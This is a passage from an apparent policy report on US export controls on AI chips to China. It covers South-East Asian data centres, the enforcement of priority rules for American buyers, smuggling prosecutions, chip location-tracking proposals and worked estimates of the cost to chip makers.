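Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of the data-centre capacity operating in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China through its owners or tenants. The share would be 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese. South-East Asian banks are the largest known lenders to the region's data centres, with 31% of syndicated loans, compared with 12% for Chinese banks. Banks in countries that Washington wants as customers could therefore bear much of the cost of keeping chips from Chinese users.

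The effect on China is harder to judge after three weeks. Alibaba said the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad and that it was still assessing the consequences (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train their models at home and run them overseas. Training, which BIS most wants to restrict, would then depend on the chips China can make, import or smuggle.

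### How the affected countries have responded

Governments in the region have been careful not to criticise Washington. Singapore called itself a "trusted international business hub" and said it didn't condone companies using their links with the country to get around other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). It is discussing the details with American officials. Malaysia said its data centres must comply with the US chip rules (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). The country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021.

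Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg that the controls would reduce demand for AI computing in the region's existing and new data centres, according to 박 (2026), in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*. A few days before the rule came out, Malaysia had said it was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of powerful chips.

These polite responses don't show that the governments agree with the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status under American export law. A government that hopes to be removed from the list has good reason to cooperate in public.

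Formal allies were not entirely safe either. The Korean report on DayOne says an earlier plan covered seven countries, including Norway and South Africa. Neither country was on the final list. Norway is a founding member of NATO and was in the Diffusion Rule's top group.

The table shows how the treatment of five countries has changed. It leaves out the additional licences for Chinese-owned buyers and for data centres with many Chinese customers.

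| Country | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | GAIN AI Act, September 2025 text | Rules in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | No cap | No licence | No licence |
| Poland | Capped | No licence | No licence |
| Singapore | Capped | No licence | Licence, except for American-owned companies |
| Malaysia | Capped | Licence | Licence, except for American-owned companies |
| UAE | Capped | Licence | Apparently no licence |

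### Whether a low rank pushes countries towards Huawei

Nvidia and the Trump administration have argued that countries denied American chips will turn to Huawei and stay with it. BIS accepts part of this argument. In its announcement of the November rule, BIS (2026) says the United States is committed to promoting "the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes.

For now, Huawei has few chips to spare for foreign customers, because Chinese companies want more than it can make. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project that would use up to 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the statement a day later. If the chips were Ascend 910Cs, they would have provided about as much computing power as 2,400 H200s, too little to replace one large Nvidia data centre. BIS had also warned that month that using Ascend chips anywhere could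 violate American export law.

A low-ranked country can't easily turn to other suppliers, since AMD's chips come under the same American rules. Its most realistic alternative for the next year or two is to rent computing power from an American cloud company. The November rule encourages this by exempting American-owned buyers. Renting keeps the country on American technology but gives it less control than owning the chips would.

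The argument will be stronger around 2030 if Huawei's production grows as much as Epoch AI's more optimistic scenario suggests. Data centres last for decades, so a government planning one now has to consider who will supply its second and third generations of chips. Frequent changes in American policy may worry that government more than a low rank. In less than two years, Singapore has gone from a cap that BIS never enforced, to no licence requirement, to a new licence requirement.

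A written rule ranking allies second would give at least some of these governments more certainty. American buyers would lose no chips in a shortage, because they would still come first, and any chips redirected to allies would come from China's share. BIS would have to check orders placed in other countries, which is harder than checking American ones, but allied governments would have a strong interest in helping.

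## How a priority rule is checked and enforced

Officials enforcing a priority rule must check whether the seller served American buyers first and whether the chips it exported went where they were licensed to go. Most of the evidence about orders is in the seller's files, while the evidence about exported chips is in warehouses and data centres abroad. The main prosecutions so far all concern where chips went, rather than false claims about supply.

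### What an official would need to see

Suppose Nvidia certifies that sending 10,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company will not delay any American order or use factory capacity that Americans need. An official who wanted to test that would need these records:

| Record | What it would show | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| American orders, with dates, quantities and prices | Who is waiting, and since when | The seller has them all; each buyer has its own |
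| Promised and actual delivery dates | Which orders are late | The seller and each buyer |
| Terms offered to foreign buyers | Whether foreigners got a better deal, which the GAIN AI Act would forbid | The seller and its foreign customers |
| Stock records | Whether the chips for China already existed | The seller and its warehouses |
| Wafer and packaging contracts | How much capacity the seller had booked | The seller and TSMC |
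| Memory contracts | How much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it had booked | The seller and the memory makers |
| Production plans | What it would have made without the Chinese order | The seller alone |

The January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires exporters to provide "necessary supporting data" for their promises about supply, but doesn't list the documents, so one exporter might send its whole order book and another a one-page summary. The rule is more specific about the volume cap: the exporter must report how many of the chips it has shipped to American customers.

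TSMC and the memory makers could fill some of the gaps, because they also know what Nvidia's competitors wanted to buy. BIS could make their cooperation a condition of the licence, though these suppliers would be reluctant to show one customer's contracts to officials dealing with another.

### Why delay and diversion are hard to prove

Suppose Nvidia shipped 10,000 H200s to China in May. It had also promised an American company 5,000 Blackwells for delivery in June, but delivered them in August. The dates prove that the American order was late, but not that the Chinese sale delayed it. A shortage of power supplies for the servers might have caused the delay.

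To blame the Chinese sale for a late American order, officials would have to show that both orders needed the same scarce input at the same time. They would have a good case if packaging was the bottleneck in April and the H200s went through the packaging lines that month, but no case if the H200s had been in a warehouse since the previous year. The seller could also avoid late orders by quoting Americans later delivery dates from the start.

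Diversion of capacity is even harder to prove, because it can happen without any late order. If TSMC adds a production line and Nvidia uses it for Chinese H200s, Nvidia can say it paid for the line only because of the Chinese order. But TSMC might otherwise have rented the line to AMD. The best evidence would be a production plan from before the Chinese order, or an email with instructions to move wafers from one chip to another. Officials are unlikely to see either unless they demand it or an employee comes forward.

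The volume cap is much easier to check, because it compares two totals. But the comparison is accurate only if the chips counted as American purchases stay in the United States. If an American company buys 100,000 H200s for use at home and later moves them to Malaysia, the purchase will already have raised China's allowance by 50,000.

Congress could make the delay test easier to enforce by putting the burden of proof on the seller. For example, if any American order was more than 90 days late, the law could presume that exports to China were the cause unless the seller showed otherwise. The seller has the records, so it is better placed than BIS to show what caused a delay.

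### Ways to check a supply certificate

Buyers know their chips are late before any official does. Small buyers may be afraid to complain, so BIS would do better to ask buyers about delays than to wait for complaints. It could start with the largest cloud companies, which place many of the orders and have less to fear from Nvidia. Buyers can't tell BIS why their chips are late, though.

An audit could cover both. BIS has promised routine checks of the certificates, and exporters must keep their records for five years. An auditor could detect late orders from a small sample. If a seller delivered 5% of its American orders late and an auditor picked 60 at random, the chance of missing every late one would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. But a sample can't prove that no order is late, which the November 2025 text of the GAIN AI Act would require. Working out why an order was late also takes engineers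 who understand chip production.

A company's statements to its investors are another useful check, because securities law penalises misleading investors. However, these statements usually describe worldwide supply and don't show whether a particular American customer is waiting.

Remarks to journalists are weaker evidence than a signed certificate. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In March 2026 Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks asked the Commerce Department to investigate whether his remarks had misled the officials who granted Nvidia's licences, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). A certificate would have made that question simpler, because giving BIS a false one is itself an offence.

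The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 set the maximum sentence for a wilful violation at 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For 10,000 H200s at $25,000 each, the maximum civil penalty would be $500 million. If the exporter gained $50 million by selling to China instead of to Americans, a 10% chance of paying the full penalty would cancel out the gain. BIS often settles for less than the maximum, so the chance of being caught would have to be higher than 10%.

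Under the export regulations, an exporter must notify BIS if an important fact in its application changes, even after BIS has granted the licence. Suppose an exporter honestly promised in March that its shipments to China wouldn't delay American ones. If a factory problem in June meant that the remaining Chinese shipments would cause delays, the exporter would have to tell BIS.

BIS can also ban a company from exporting anything. This threat is hardly credible against Nvidia, which earned more than half its revenue abroad in 2024, because a ban would also cut off allied customers. BIS could more quickly refuse Nvidia's next licence for China, which would not require proof in court. In *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff expected that only exporters with "the courage and wherewithal" would apply. Companies have since applied to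 export 3.4 million chips, so the risk has evidently not deterred large exporters.

### How chips reach China despite the controls

Smuggling usually begins with a sale that looks legal. A company in a country allowed to buy AI chips orders servers, says it will use them there, and sends them on to China. The chip maker may never deal with the final buyer, because it sells many chips to server makers, which sell to other companies. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which is not smuggling and was mostly legal until November 2026.

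Huang argued in 2025 that nobody can carry off a Grace Blackwell system in a backpack because it weighs nearly two tons. But the servers in the largest case were allegedly shipped as freight, where weight isn't much of an obstacle if the paperwork looks right.

Nobody knows how many chips have reached China this way. A letter from Warren to Nvidia, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cites two very different figures. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that smugglers had moved $1 billion of Nvidia's chips to China after the Trump administration tightened controls. Culper Research, an investment firm that profits if Nvidia's share price falls, alleged in May 2026 that China still accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue, which would be tens of billions of dollars a year. Culper's figure also includes sales through South-East Asian intermediaries, some of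 which may have been legal.

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites an estimate that more than a million of Nvidia's deliberately slowed chips have reached China through grey markets since 2022. The figure is hard to believe as an estimate of smuggling, because Nvidia could legally sell such chips to China for most of that period.

### The main cases

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement on 16 November that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. The table lists the main American cases and what is known about each.

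| Case | Amount alleged | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion | One guilty plea; a co-founder denies the charges |
| Network dealing in H100s and H200s | $160 million | Prosecutors announced the case in December 2025 |
| Shipments through Malaysia and Thailand | Millions of dollars | Prosecutors announced arrests in November 2025 |
| Megaspeed, Singapore | No official figure | Criminal investigation; no reported charges as of 11 November 2026 |
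| OBON, Thailand | No official figure | Press reports in May 2026 that officials suspected it of supplying Alibaba |

The American company Super Micro builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun and a sales manager in Taiwan with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. Warren's letter gives $510 million for the same indictment, a figure that probably covers only some of the shipments.

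Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself, which has cut ties with all three men.

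Taiwan also indicted nine people in August 2026 for allegedly forging documents to hide illegal exports of servers, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). They reportedly include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees.

If each chip and its share of the server cost $35,000, $2.5 billion would buy about 71,000 chips, not far below the roughly 100,000 H200s that licensed buyers in mainland China may have received by November 2026. A priority rule would lose much of its effect if it held back legal sales while smuggling continued on this scale.

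The case also shows the limits of inspections. According to the indictment, after the real servers had gone to China, Sun helped set out dummy servers in December 2025 and lied to a Commerce Department officer who had come to see the equipment supposedly in storage.

Much less is established about Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought Nvidia's chips. The two departments said in their joint statement that Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) noted that neither Megaspeed nor Nvidia had been reported as facing charges by 11 November.

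*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a less flattering account of the handover from the New York Times. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel emailed the agents and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had permitted the contact. The agents declined a meeting, and a Commerce official said Kessler told them to follow the rules in handling the case. Some officials still feared that the contact could taint the case, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work. The joint statement does not mention the emails.

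Huang's affair with a former Megaspeed executive, which led to his brief resignation in November 2026, helped to speed up policy. Three chip measures gained momentum in Congress (Shepardson and Freifeld), and Nvidia announced bigger export-control programmes on 30 November (Dille 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille 2026) calls the November rule on remote access the first policy response to the scandal. But the law firm Wiley described that rule as "long-awaited", so the affair probably affected its timing more than its content.

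### Checks on the chip and the buyer in the January rule

The January rule's strictest checks are on the chips themselves. A laboratory picks and tests a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips' speed, memory capacity and links to other chips do not exceed what the application says. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the tests there, and have no financial stake in anyone involved in the sale.

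The exporter chooses and pays the laboratory, so the laboratory has some reason to favour the exporter. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and exporters that use it then lose access to the easier review until they find another. The tests should reliably catch a Blackwell labelled as an H200, but they don't show where a correctly labelled H200 goes after testing.

The rule relies mostly on the buyer's word that military users and other banned customers won't have access to the chips. The Chinese company describes how it will keep them off its computers, and the exporter passes the description to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The exporter must also describe the site's physical security and confirm that the chips are not for military use. American officials can inspect a site in China only if Beijing cooperates.

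The exporter can't simply accept what a buyer tells it. Many violations depend on what the exporter knew, and under BIS guidance quoted in Warren's letter, a company that ignores unexplained "red flags" risks being treated as if it had known the truth. One red flag might be a new company with no data centre ordering thousands of chips. Sellers therefore have good reason to question buyers, though a careful smuggler will have prepared answers.

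### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where an AI chip is after it leaves the United States. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. It is one of the three chip bills in the defence legislation whose text the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December 2026. Congress had not passed it as of 9 December.

The 2025 version of the Chip Security Act would have required location checks within 180 days. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows a year and requires only techniques that are feasible on the day the act becomes law, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The Commerce Department would choose among methods such as inspections, written statements from companies and electronic location signals. The negotiated text may differ.

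The electronic method depends on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside it, and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be no farther away than:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 400 kilometres away, which is consistent with being in a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds.

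False network addresses and artificial delays both slow the reply and make the chip look farther from Singapore, which weakens the objection, reported by CSIS, that users could fool the system with them. A signal from Shenzhen cannot travel faster than light. The greater danger is that someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to have another machine near the server answer in the chip's place.

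Stronger objections are that some data centres are kept off the internet for security reasons, and that a chip can't reply when it is switched off. Most of the roughly 600,000 H200s reported to be in Hong Kong would not have replied. A missing reply is therefore a reason to investigate, but not proof of smuggling.

A chip's location also reveals little about how it is used, as CSIS points out. A chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. For H200s sold to China under licence, a location check accurate to a few hundred kilometres couldn't show whether they were in Tencent's data centre or an army laboratory in the same city.

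The cost seems manageable. CSIS estimates that Nvidia would need a software update costing less than $1 million and a network of 100 to 500 servers costing $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Compliance staff would add to that. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). No written record of that conversation exists, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

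CSIS worries more about buyers' trust. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied building in any backdoors. CSIS also notes that the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device whose keys the government would have held, helped foreign competitors sell alternatives. This objection will matter more if Huawei has chips to export.

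Rehman, who says she has no legal background, points out that the March text calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be random, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case support her point, but a surprise visit might not have exposed them either. An inspector would also need to have the servers switched on and verify each chip's identity electronically. Written statements would add the least, since people willing to deceive an inspector will also sign a false form.

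### Whether BIS can do the job

BIS is small for the work it has to do. In March 2025 the White House withheld $20 million from the bureau, 10.5% of its budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. That puts the full budget at about $190 million, roughly what Nvidia's data-centre business earned in revenue every four hours in the quarter to October 2026. The budget may have grown since then. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists BIS among the agencies receiving "targeted investments".

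BIS's budget is still enough to check supply certificates properly. The 879,868 chips approved by May 2026 came from only 21 applications, an average of about 42,000 chips each. If five specialists spent two months on every application, BIS would need fewer than 18 full-time staff. At $200,000 each, they would cost $3.5 million, or less than 2% of the 2025 budget. If each chip sold for $25,000, the 25% tariff on the chips in an average application would bring the Treasury about $260 million, more than BIS's entire 2025 budget.

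Tracking chips around the world is a much bigger job. CSIS recommends more investigators, more officials posted to places such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, and better data on supply chains. It argues that tracking devices can't replace these. But the devices could help a small staff decide where to look, since inspectors could start with the chips that had stopped responding.

BIS has been slow as well. It began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and visited the company in June 2025, yet no charges had been reported by mid-November 2026. According to the indictment, the Super Micro scheme began around October 2023, but prosecutors didn't bring charges until March 2026. Penalties imposed years later may deter future smugglers, but they don't recover the chips. The most useful time to check a supply certificate is therefore before the shipment leaves the United States.

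The two departments said in their joint statement that penalties across all export-control cases had risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration. They gave no totals, so it is hard to tell whether BIS is catching more companies or imposing a few very large fines. According to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), pending legislation could raise fines further.

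At the same time, BIS is giving companies less help. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes a department that stresses enforcement and engages less with industry. This is a problem for a priority rule, because an exporter needs to know what BIS considers a "normal lead time" before it can promise to respect one. A bipartisan Senate bill to reform the bureau's licensing would set up technical advisory committees (Bennet, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*). Experts on chip production could help officials judge claims about factory capacity, provided they didn't work for the exporter or its competitors.

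## What priority rules cost chip makers

Most published figures for chip makers' losses in China measure the cost of a ban, or of a licence requirement that worked like one. A priority rule costs less if the seller can find another buyer, because the seller then loses only the difference between the Chinese sale and the next best one, plus the cost of any delay and uncertainty the rule causes.

### What the companies have reported

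The table shows Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China, including Hong Kong. The yearly figures come from *Segment Information*, a note to Nvidia's accounts, and the last row comes from its filing for the quarter to April 2026.

| Period | From China, $ billion | Total, $ billion | China's share | American share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | 12.3 | 60.9 | 20% | 52% |
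| Year to January 2025 | 25.0 | 130.5 | 19% | 59% |
| Year to January 2026 | 19.7 | 215.9 | 9% | 69% |
| February to April 2026 | 4.6 | 81.6 | 6% | 78% |

China's share fell mainly because sales elsewhere grew so fast. If Chinese customers had kept buying $25 billion a year, their share in the year to January 2026 would still have dropped to about 11%.

The figures cover all of Nvidia's products. In the quarter to April 2026, the company shipped no Hopper data-centre chips to China, compared with $4.6 billion worth a year earlier. It could still sell gaming and workstation cards there. The figures may also include Chinese server makers' purchases for customers in other countries. American Action Forum puts China at only 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, probably because Nvidia had not yet started counting customers by headquarters.

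AMD earned 24% of its 2024 revenue in China, according to American Action Forum, but that figure includes ordinary processors for computers and servers. AMD reported about $390 million in sales of the MI308, its AI chip for China, in the last quarter of 2025. It expected about $100 million in the following quarter, according to Sun (2026). For comparison, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) puts AMD's total data-centre revenue at $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

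The best-known loss is the $4.5 billion that Nvidia wrote off after the government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, because the company had stock and purchase commitments for a chip that few buyers outside China wanted. Nvidia also expected to lose $10.5 billion of revenue in half a year, according to *Nvidia's CEO blasted Trump policy that will cost the company $10.5 billion* (Sternlicht, 2025). Adding the two figures would overstate the damage, because some of the lost revenue would have come from selling the stock that Nvidia wrote off. If a chip cost $3,000 to make and would have sold for $12,000, the company is $12,000 worse off, not $15,000.

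Licences granted in August 2025 brought back very little of this business. Nvidia reported in its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* that it sold about $60 million of H20s under them. AMD recovered more. At the end of the year, it reversed about $360 million of the roughly $800 million it had set aside for unsold MI308s and related costs.

A simple priority rule would probably not have caused these losses, since few American buyers would have claimed chips that Nvidia had slowed down for China. But a rule like S. 3150, the November 2025 version of the GAIN AI Act, could have, because it would have blocked H20 exports whenever an American order for a comparable chip was late.

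Nvidia no longer includes AI chip sales to China in its revenue forecasts. In August 2026 it forecast revenue of $108 billion for the next quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre processors to China. It took in $115.8 billion, of which only $2.4 billion came from licensed Hopper chips for China. Nvidia forecast $130 billion for the following quarter, again assuming no such sales, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*.

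### Costs that come from priority itself

Under S. 3150, a seller might wait six weeks for American buyers to request chips and commit to buying them. Suppose it has agreed to sell 10,000 H200s to a Chinese company for $25,000 each, or $250 million. If borrowing costs 10% a year, a six-week delay costs about $2.9 million. If the chips also lose 30% of their value in a year, the delay reduces their value by another $8.7 million. The two losses total less than 5% of the sale.

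The seller could shorten the wait by publishing its notice while the chips were still in production, if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allowed that. The January 2026 rule has no waiting period for American buyers. David Sacks, quoted in Thomas Howell's article for CSIS, called excessive bureaucratic delays "a gift for Huawei", but that complaint applies to any slow licensing system, with or without priority rules.

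Uncertainty could cost the seller more than the delay. A Chinese company that could lose the chips to an American buyer might not sign a contract or pay a deposit, or it might ask for a discount. A 5% discount would cost the seller $12.5 million on this sale, slightly more than a six-week delay would.

Priority alone has so far shown little sign of stopping Chinese companies from ordering. Exporters applied to send them 3.4 million chips under the January rule, even though exporters must keep putting American orders first after they get a licence. But applications are not firm contracts. BGR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims The Company Now Has 'Zero Percent'* cites a Reuters source who complained that H200 contracts were "too restrictive" and had not led to purchases. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, instead blamed Beijing for the lack of purchases.

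The risk is greater when the seller has to reserve production capacity. Nvidia sometimes faces lead times of more than 12 months, and it places non-cancellable orders with its suppliers. To sell to China next year, it may have to order wafers and memory before it knows whether late American orders will block the export. If the export is blocked, Nvidia needs another buyer for the chips. If it doesn't order in time, it may have nothing to sell when the rule would allow the export.

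This risk is large only for chips that Americans don't want. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. If each cost $6,250 to make, the whole stock cost about $4.4 billion, close to the H20 write-off. S. 3150 could block H200 exports because of late Blackwell orders, even if no American wanted an H200. Congress could avoid much of this cost by exempting chips made before the law took effect. An exemption for all stock would be easier to abuse, because sellers could stockpile older chips for China.

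Sellers would also have to reveal some business information. Even if the notice left out the buyer's name, a competitor could guess it from the ten Chinese companies approved to buy H200s and offer that buyer its own chips. Brookings argues that foreign chip makers would exploit this advantage. Huawei would gain little as long as it can't make enough chips. Ordinary licensing has already exposed more than the notice would, since the records Brian Mast published in November 2026 show how many chips BIS approved for particular Chinese buyers.

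China could also penalize chip makers for following priority rules. In September 2025 Chinese antitrust regulators issued a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them weaker chips, as American export controls required. They said this violated the terms on which China had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. A law that put Chinese customers last would give the regulators grounds for a similar complaint. Nvidia has told investors that it could face fines or restrictions on its business, but not how large they might be.

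### Whether American buyers could push prices down

Brookings argues that the GAIN AI Act would keep American chip makers from getting a fair market price, both at home and abroad. It doesn't explain step by step how, but one possibility is that a Chinese company agrees to pay $25,000 a chip and an American buyer then asks for the same chips at $15,000. If that request is enough to block the export, the seller has to accept the lower price, find another buyer or keep the chips.

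The September 2025 text and the House bill both rule this out by requiring the American buyer to accept the terms on offer. S. 3150 doesn't specify a price, so the objection has some basis there. But the buyer would still have to take "material steps" to complete the purchase, which seems hard to do at a price the seller has refused.

A shortage would also protect the seller from the low offer, because the bill lets it choose among American customers. If other Americans will pay $25,000, it can sell to them instead. The low offer works best when few other Americans want the chip, which is roughly true of the H200.

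In its report for the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia warned that the bill could let private Americans "review and overturn" the government's licensing decisions. This exaggerates what S. 3150 would allow, because American buyers would make their claims before the seller applied for a licence. They could stop an application, but not cancel a licence that BIS had granted.

The bill's ban on giving foreigners better prices is a more definite restriction. Suppose Chinese companies will buy 100,000 chips at $22,000 each, and Americans pay $25,000 for the same model. If the seller expects to sell Americans 20,000 of them, cutting the American price to $22,000 costs $60 million and allows a $2.2 billion Chinese sale. If it expects to sell Americans a million, the price cut costs $3 billion, so the seller would do better to give up the Chinese sale. The ban therefore costs sellers little on old chips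 that few Americans still buy, and much more on chips that Americans buy in large numbers. It doesn't stop sellers from charging Chinese companies more.

Brookings discloses that Amazon and Microsoft donate to it, and says that donors do not influence its articles. Both companies buy large numbers of AI chips and would benefit from lower prices, so the donations don't give Brookings an obvious reason to oppose the bill, although both companies also design their own chips.

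### Why a severe shortage makes the rule cheap

Supporters of a priority rule say that Americans are waiting for chips, while chip makers say that serving Americans first would cost them a lot of money. They are unlikely to both be right about the same chips, because putting China last costs a seller very little if other buyers would take every chip at the same price. A large cost would mean that some of the chips probably have no other buyer at that price, and that the shortage is weaker than supporters say.

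Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that it couldn't meet demand, so it could probably replace most of the sales it lost in China.

The argument has two gaps, though. Chinese companies may offer more than anyone else because they can't legally import better chips. A seller that has to refuse them then loses money even if it sells every chip to someone else. The chip in short supply may also not be the one for sale. If overdue Blackwell orders block the export of finished H200s, the seller could lose the whole H200 sale.

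### What one blocked sale would cost

Suppose again that the seller has a Chinese buyer for 10,000 H200s at $25,000 each. Each chip costs $6,250 to make, so the gross margin is 75%, about Nvidia's average. If the seller has not made the chips yet, it could use the memory and silicon to make about 4,900 B300s instead. The example assumes a B300 costs $14,000 to make and sells for $50,000. It leaves out the 25% tariff on chips bound for China.

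| What happens if the rule blocks the sale | Profit from selling to China | Profit without that sale | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans buy all 10,000 at $25,000 | $187.5 million | $187.5 million | Nothing |
| The seller makes 4,900 B300s instead | $187.5 million | $176.4 million | $11.1 million |
| Americans buy 4,000 at $25,000, and others buy 6,000 at $15,000 | $187.5 million | $127.5 million | $60 million |
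| Americans buy all 10,000 at $25,000, but China would have paid $40,000 | $337.5 million | $187.5 million | $150 million |
| Nobody else wants the finished chips | $187.5 million | A loss of $62.5 million | $250 million |

The result for the B300 depends heavily on its price. At $40,000 each instead of $50,000, the 4,900 chips would earn about $127 million, and the rule would cost the seller $60 million.

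The tariff makes the Chinese sale less attractive. Nvidia has warned that it may not be able to pass the tariff on to its customers. If the Chinese buyer pays $25,000 including the tariff, the seller keeps $20,000 a chip and earns $137.5 million. The seller would make about $39 million more by producing B300s, so it would have good reason to serve Chinese buyers last even without a priority rule.

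At recent sales volumes, the cost to Nvidia as a whole is small. If a priority rule had blocked all $2.4 billion of its licensed Hopper sales to China in the October quarter, and nobody else had wanted the chips, Nvidia would have lost less than 4% of its net profit. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that profit as $65.3 billion.

Jensen Huang estimates the Chinese market at $50 billion, but most of it is already closed to Nvidia because Washington refuses to license Blackwells and Beijing limits chip imports. Removing the priority test from the January rule would not change either policy, so the test costs Nvidia much less than his estimate suggests.

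### What the example leaves out

A customer who can't get chips now may not come back later. Suppose the Chinese company might buy another 20,000 chips in 2030, when supply could be plentiful, at a profit to the seller of $18,750 each, or $375 million in total. If being last in line now cuts the chance of that sale from 50% to 30%, the seller's expected loss is $75 million, almost seven times the $11.1 million it loses by switching to B300s.

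Nobody can measure well how likely a Chinese company is to buy from Nvidia later. Beijing's plan to replace foreign chips already lowers that chance, whatever Washington does. A ban would probably lower it further than a priority rule would, because the company would have no recent experience with Nvidia's products.

Huang says that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market has fallen to zero and that American policy has "largely backfired". BGR puts the earlier share at around 70%. The fall reflects both American restrictions and Chinese import limits, so it doesn't show how much business Nvidia would lose if Chinese companies could still buy the chips that American buyers left.

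American chip makers could also lose sales outside China because of software. Nvidia expects open AI models, which anyone can download, to increase demand for its chips worldwide, and some of the most popular ones are Chinese. If developers such as DeepSeek adapted their models to Huawei's chips first, companies in other countries might have more reason to buy from Huawei. Nvidia lists limits on its support for Chinese models among the risks to its business, but companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is not a forecast.

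The example also assumes that demand outside China stays strong. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). At the production costs implied by its current forecast, those commitments would cover more than two and a half years of output, though Nvidia expects to grow and use the supplies sooner. If Nvidia turned out not to need a tenth of them, the excess would be $39 billion, almost nine times the H20 write-off.

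Chinese buyers could help absorb the surplus. TechInsights estimates unrestricted Chinese demand at $40 billion to $50 billion a year. At Nvidia's expected margin, sales of that size would use supplies worth roughly $11 billion to $14 billion, or about a third of the surplus in this example.

In these conditions, a priority rule would be much better for Nvidia than a ban, because it would allow exports once American buyers were no longer waiting for chips. But those exports might resume too late to prevent a write-off. Under S. 3150, one late American order could still block exports even if Nvidia had a surplus of another kind of chip.

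### Who would gain

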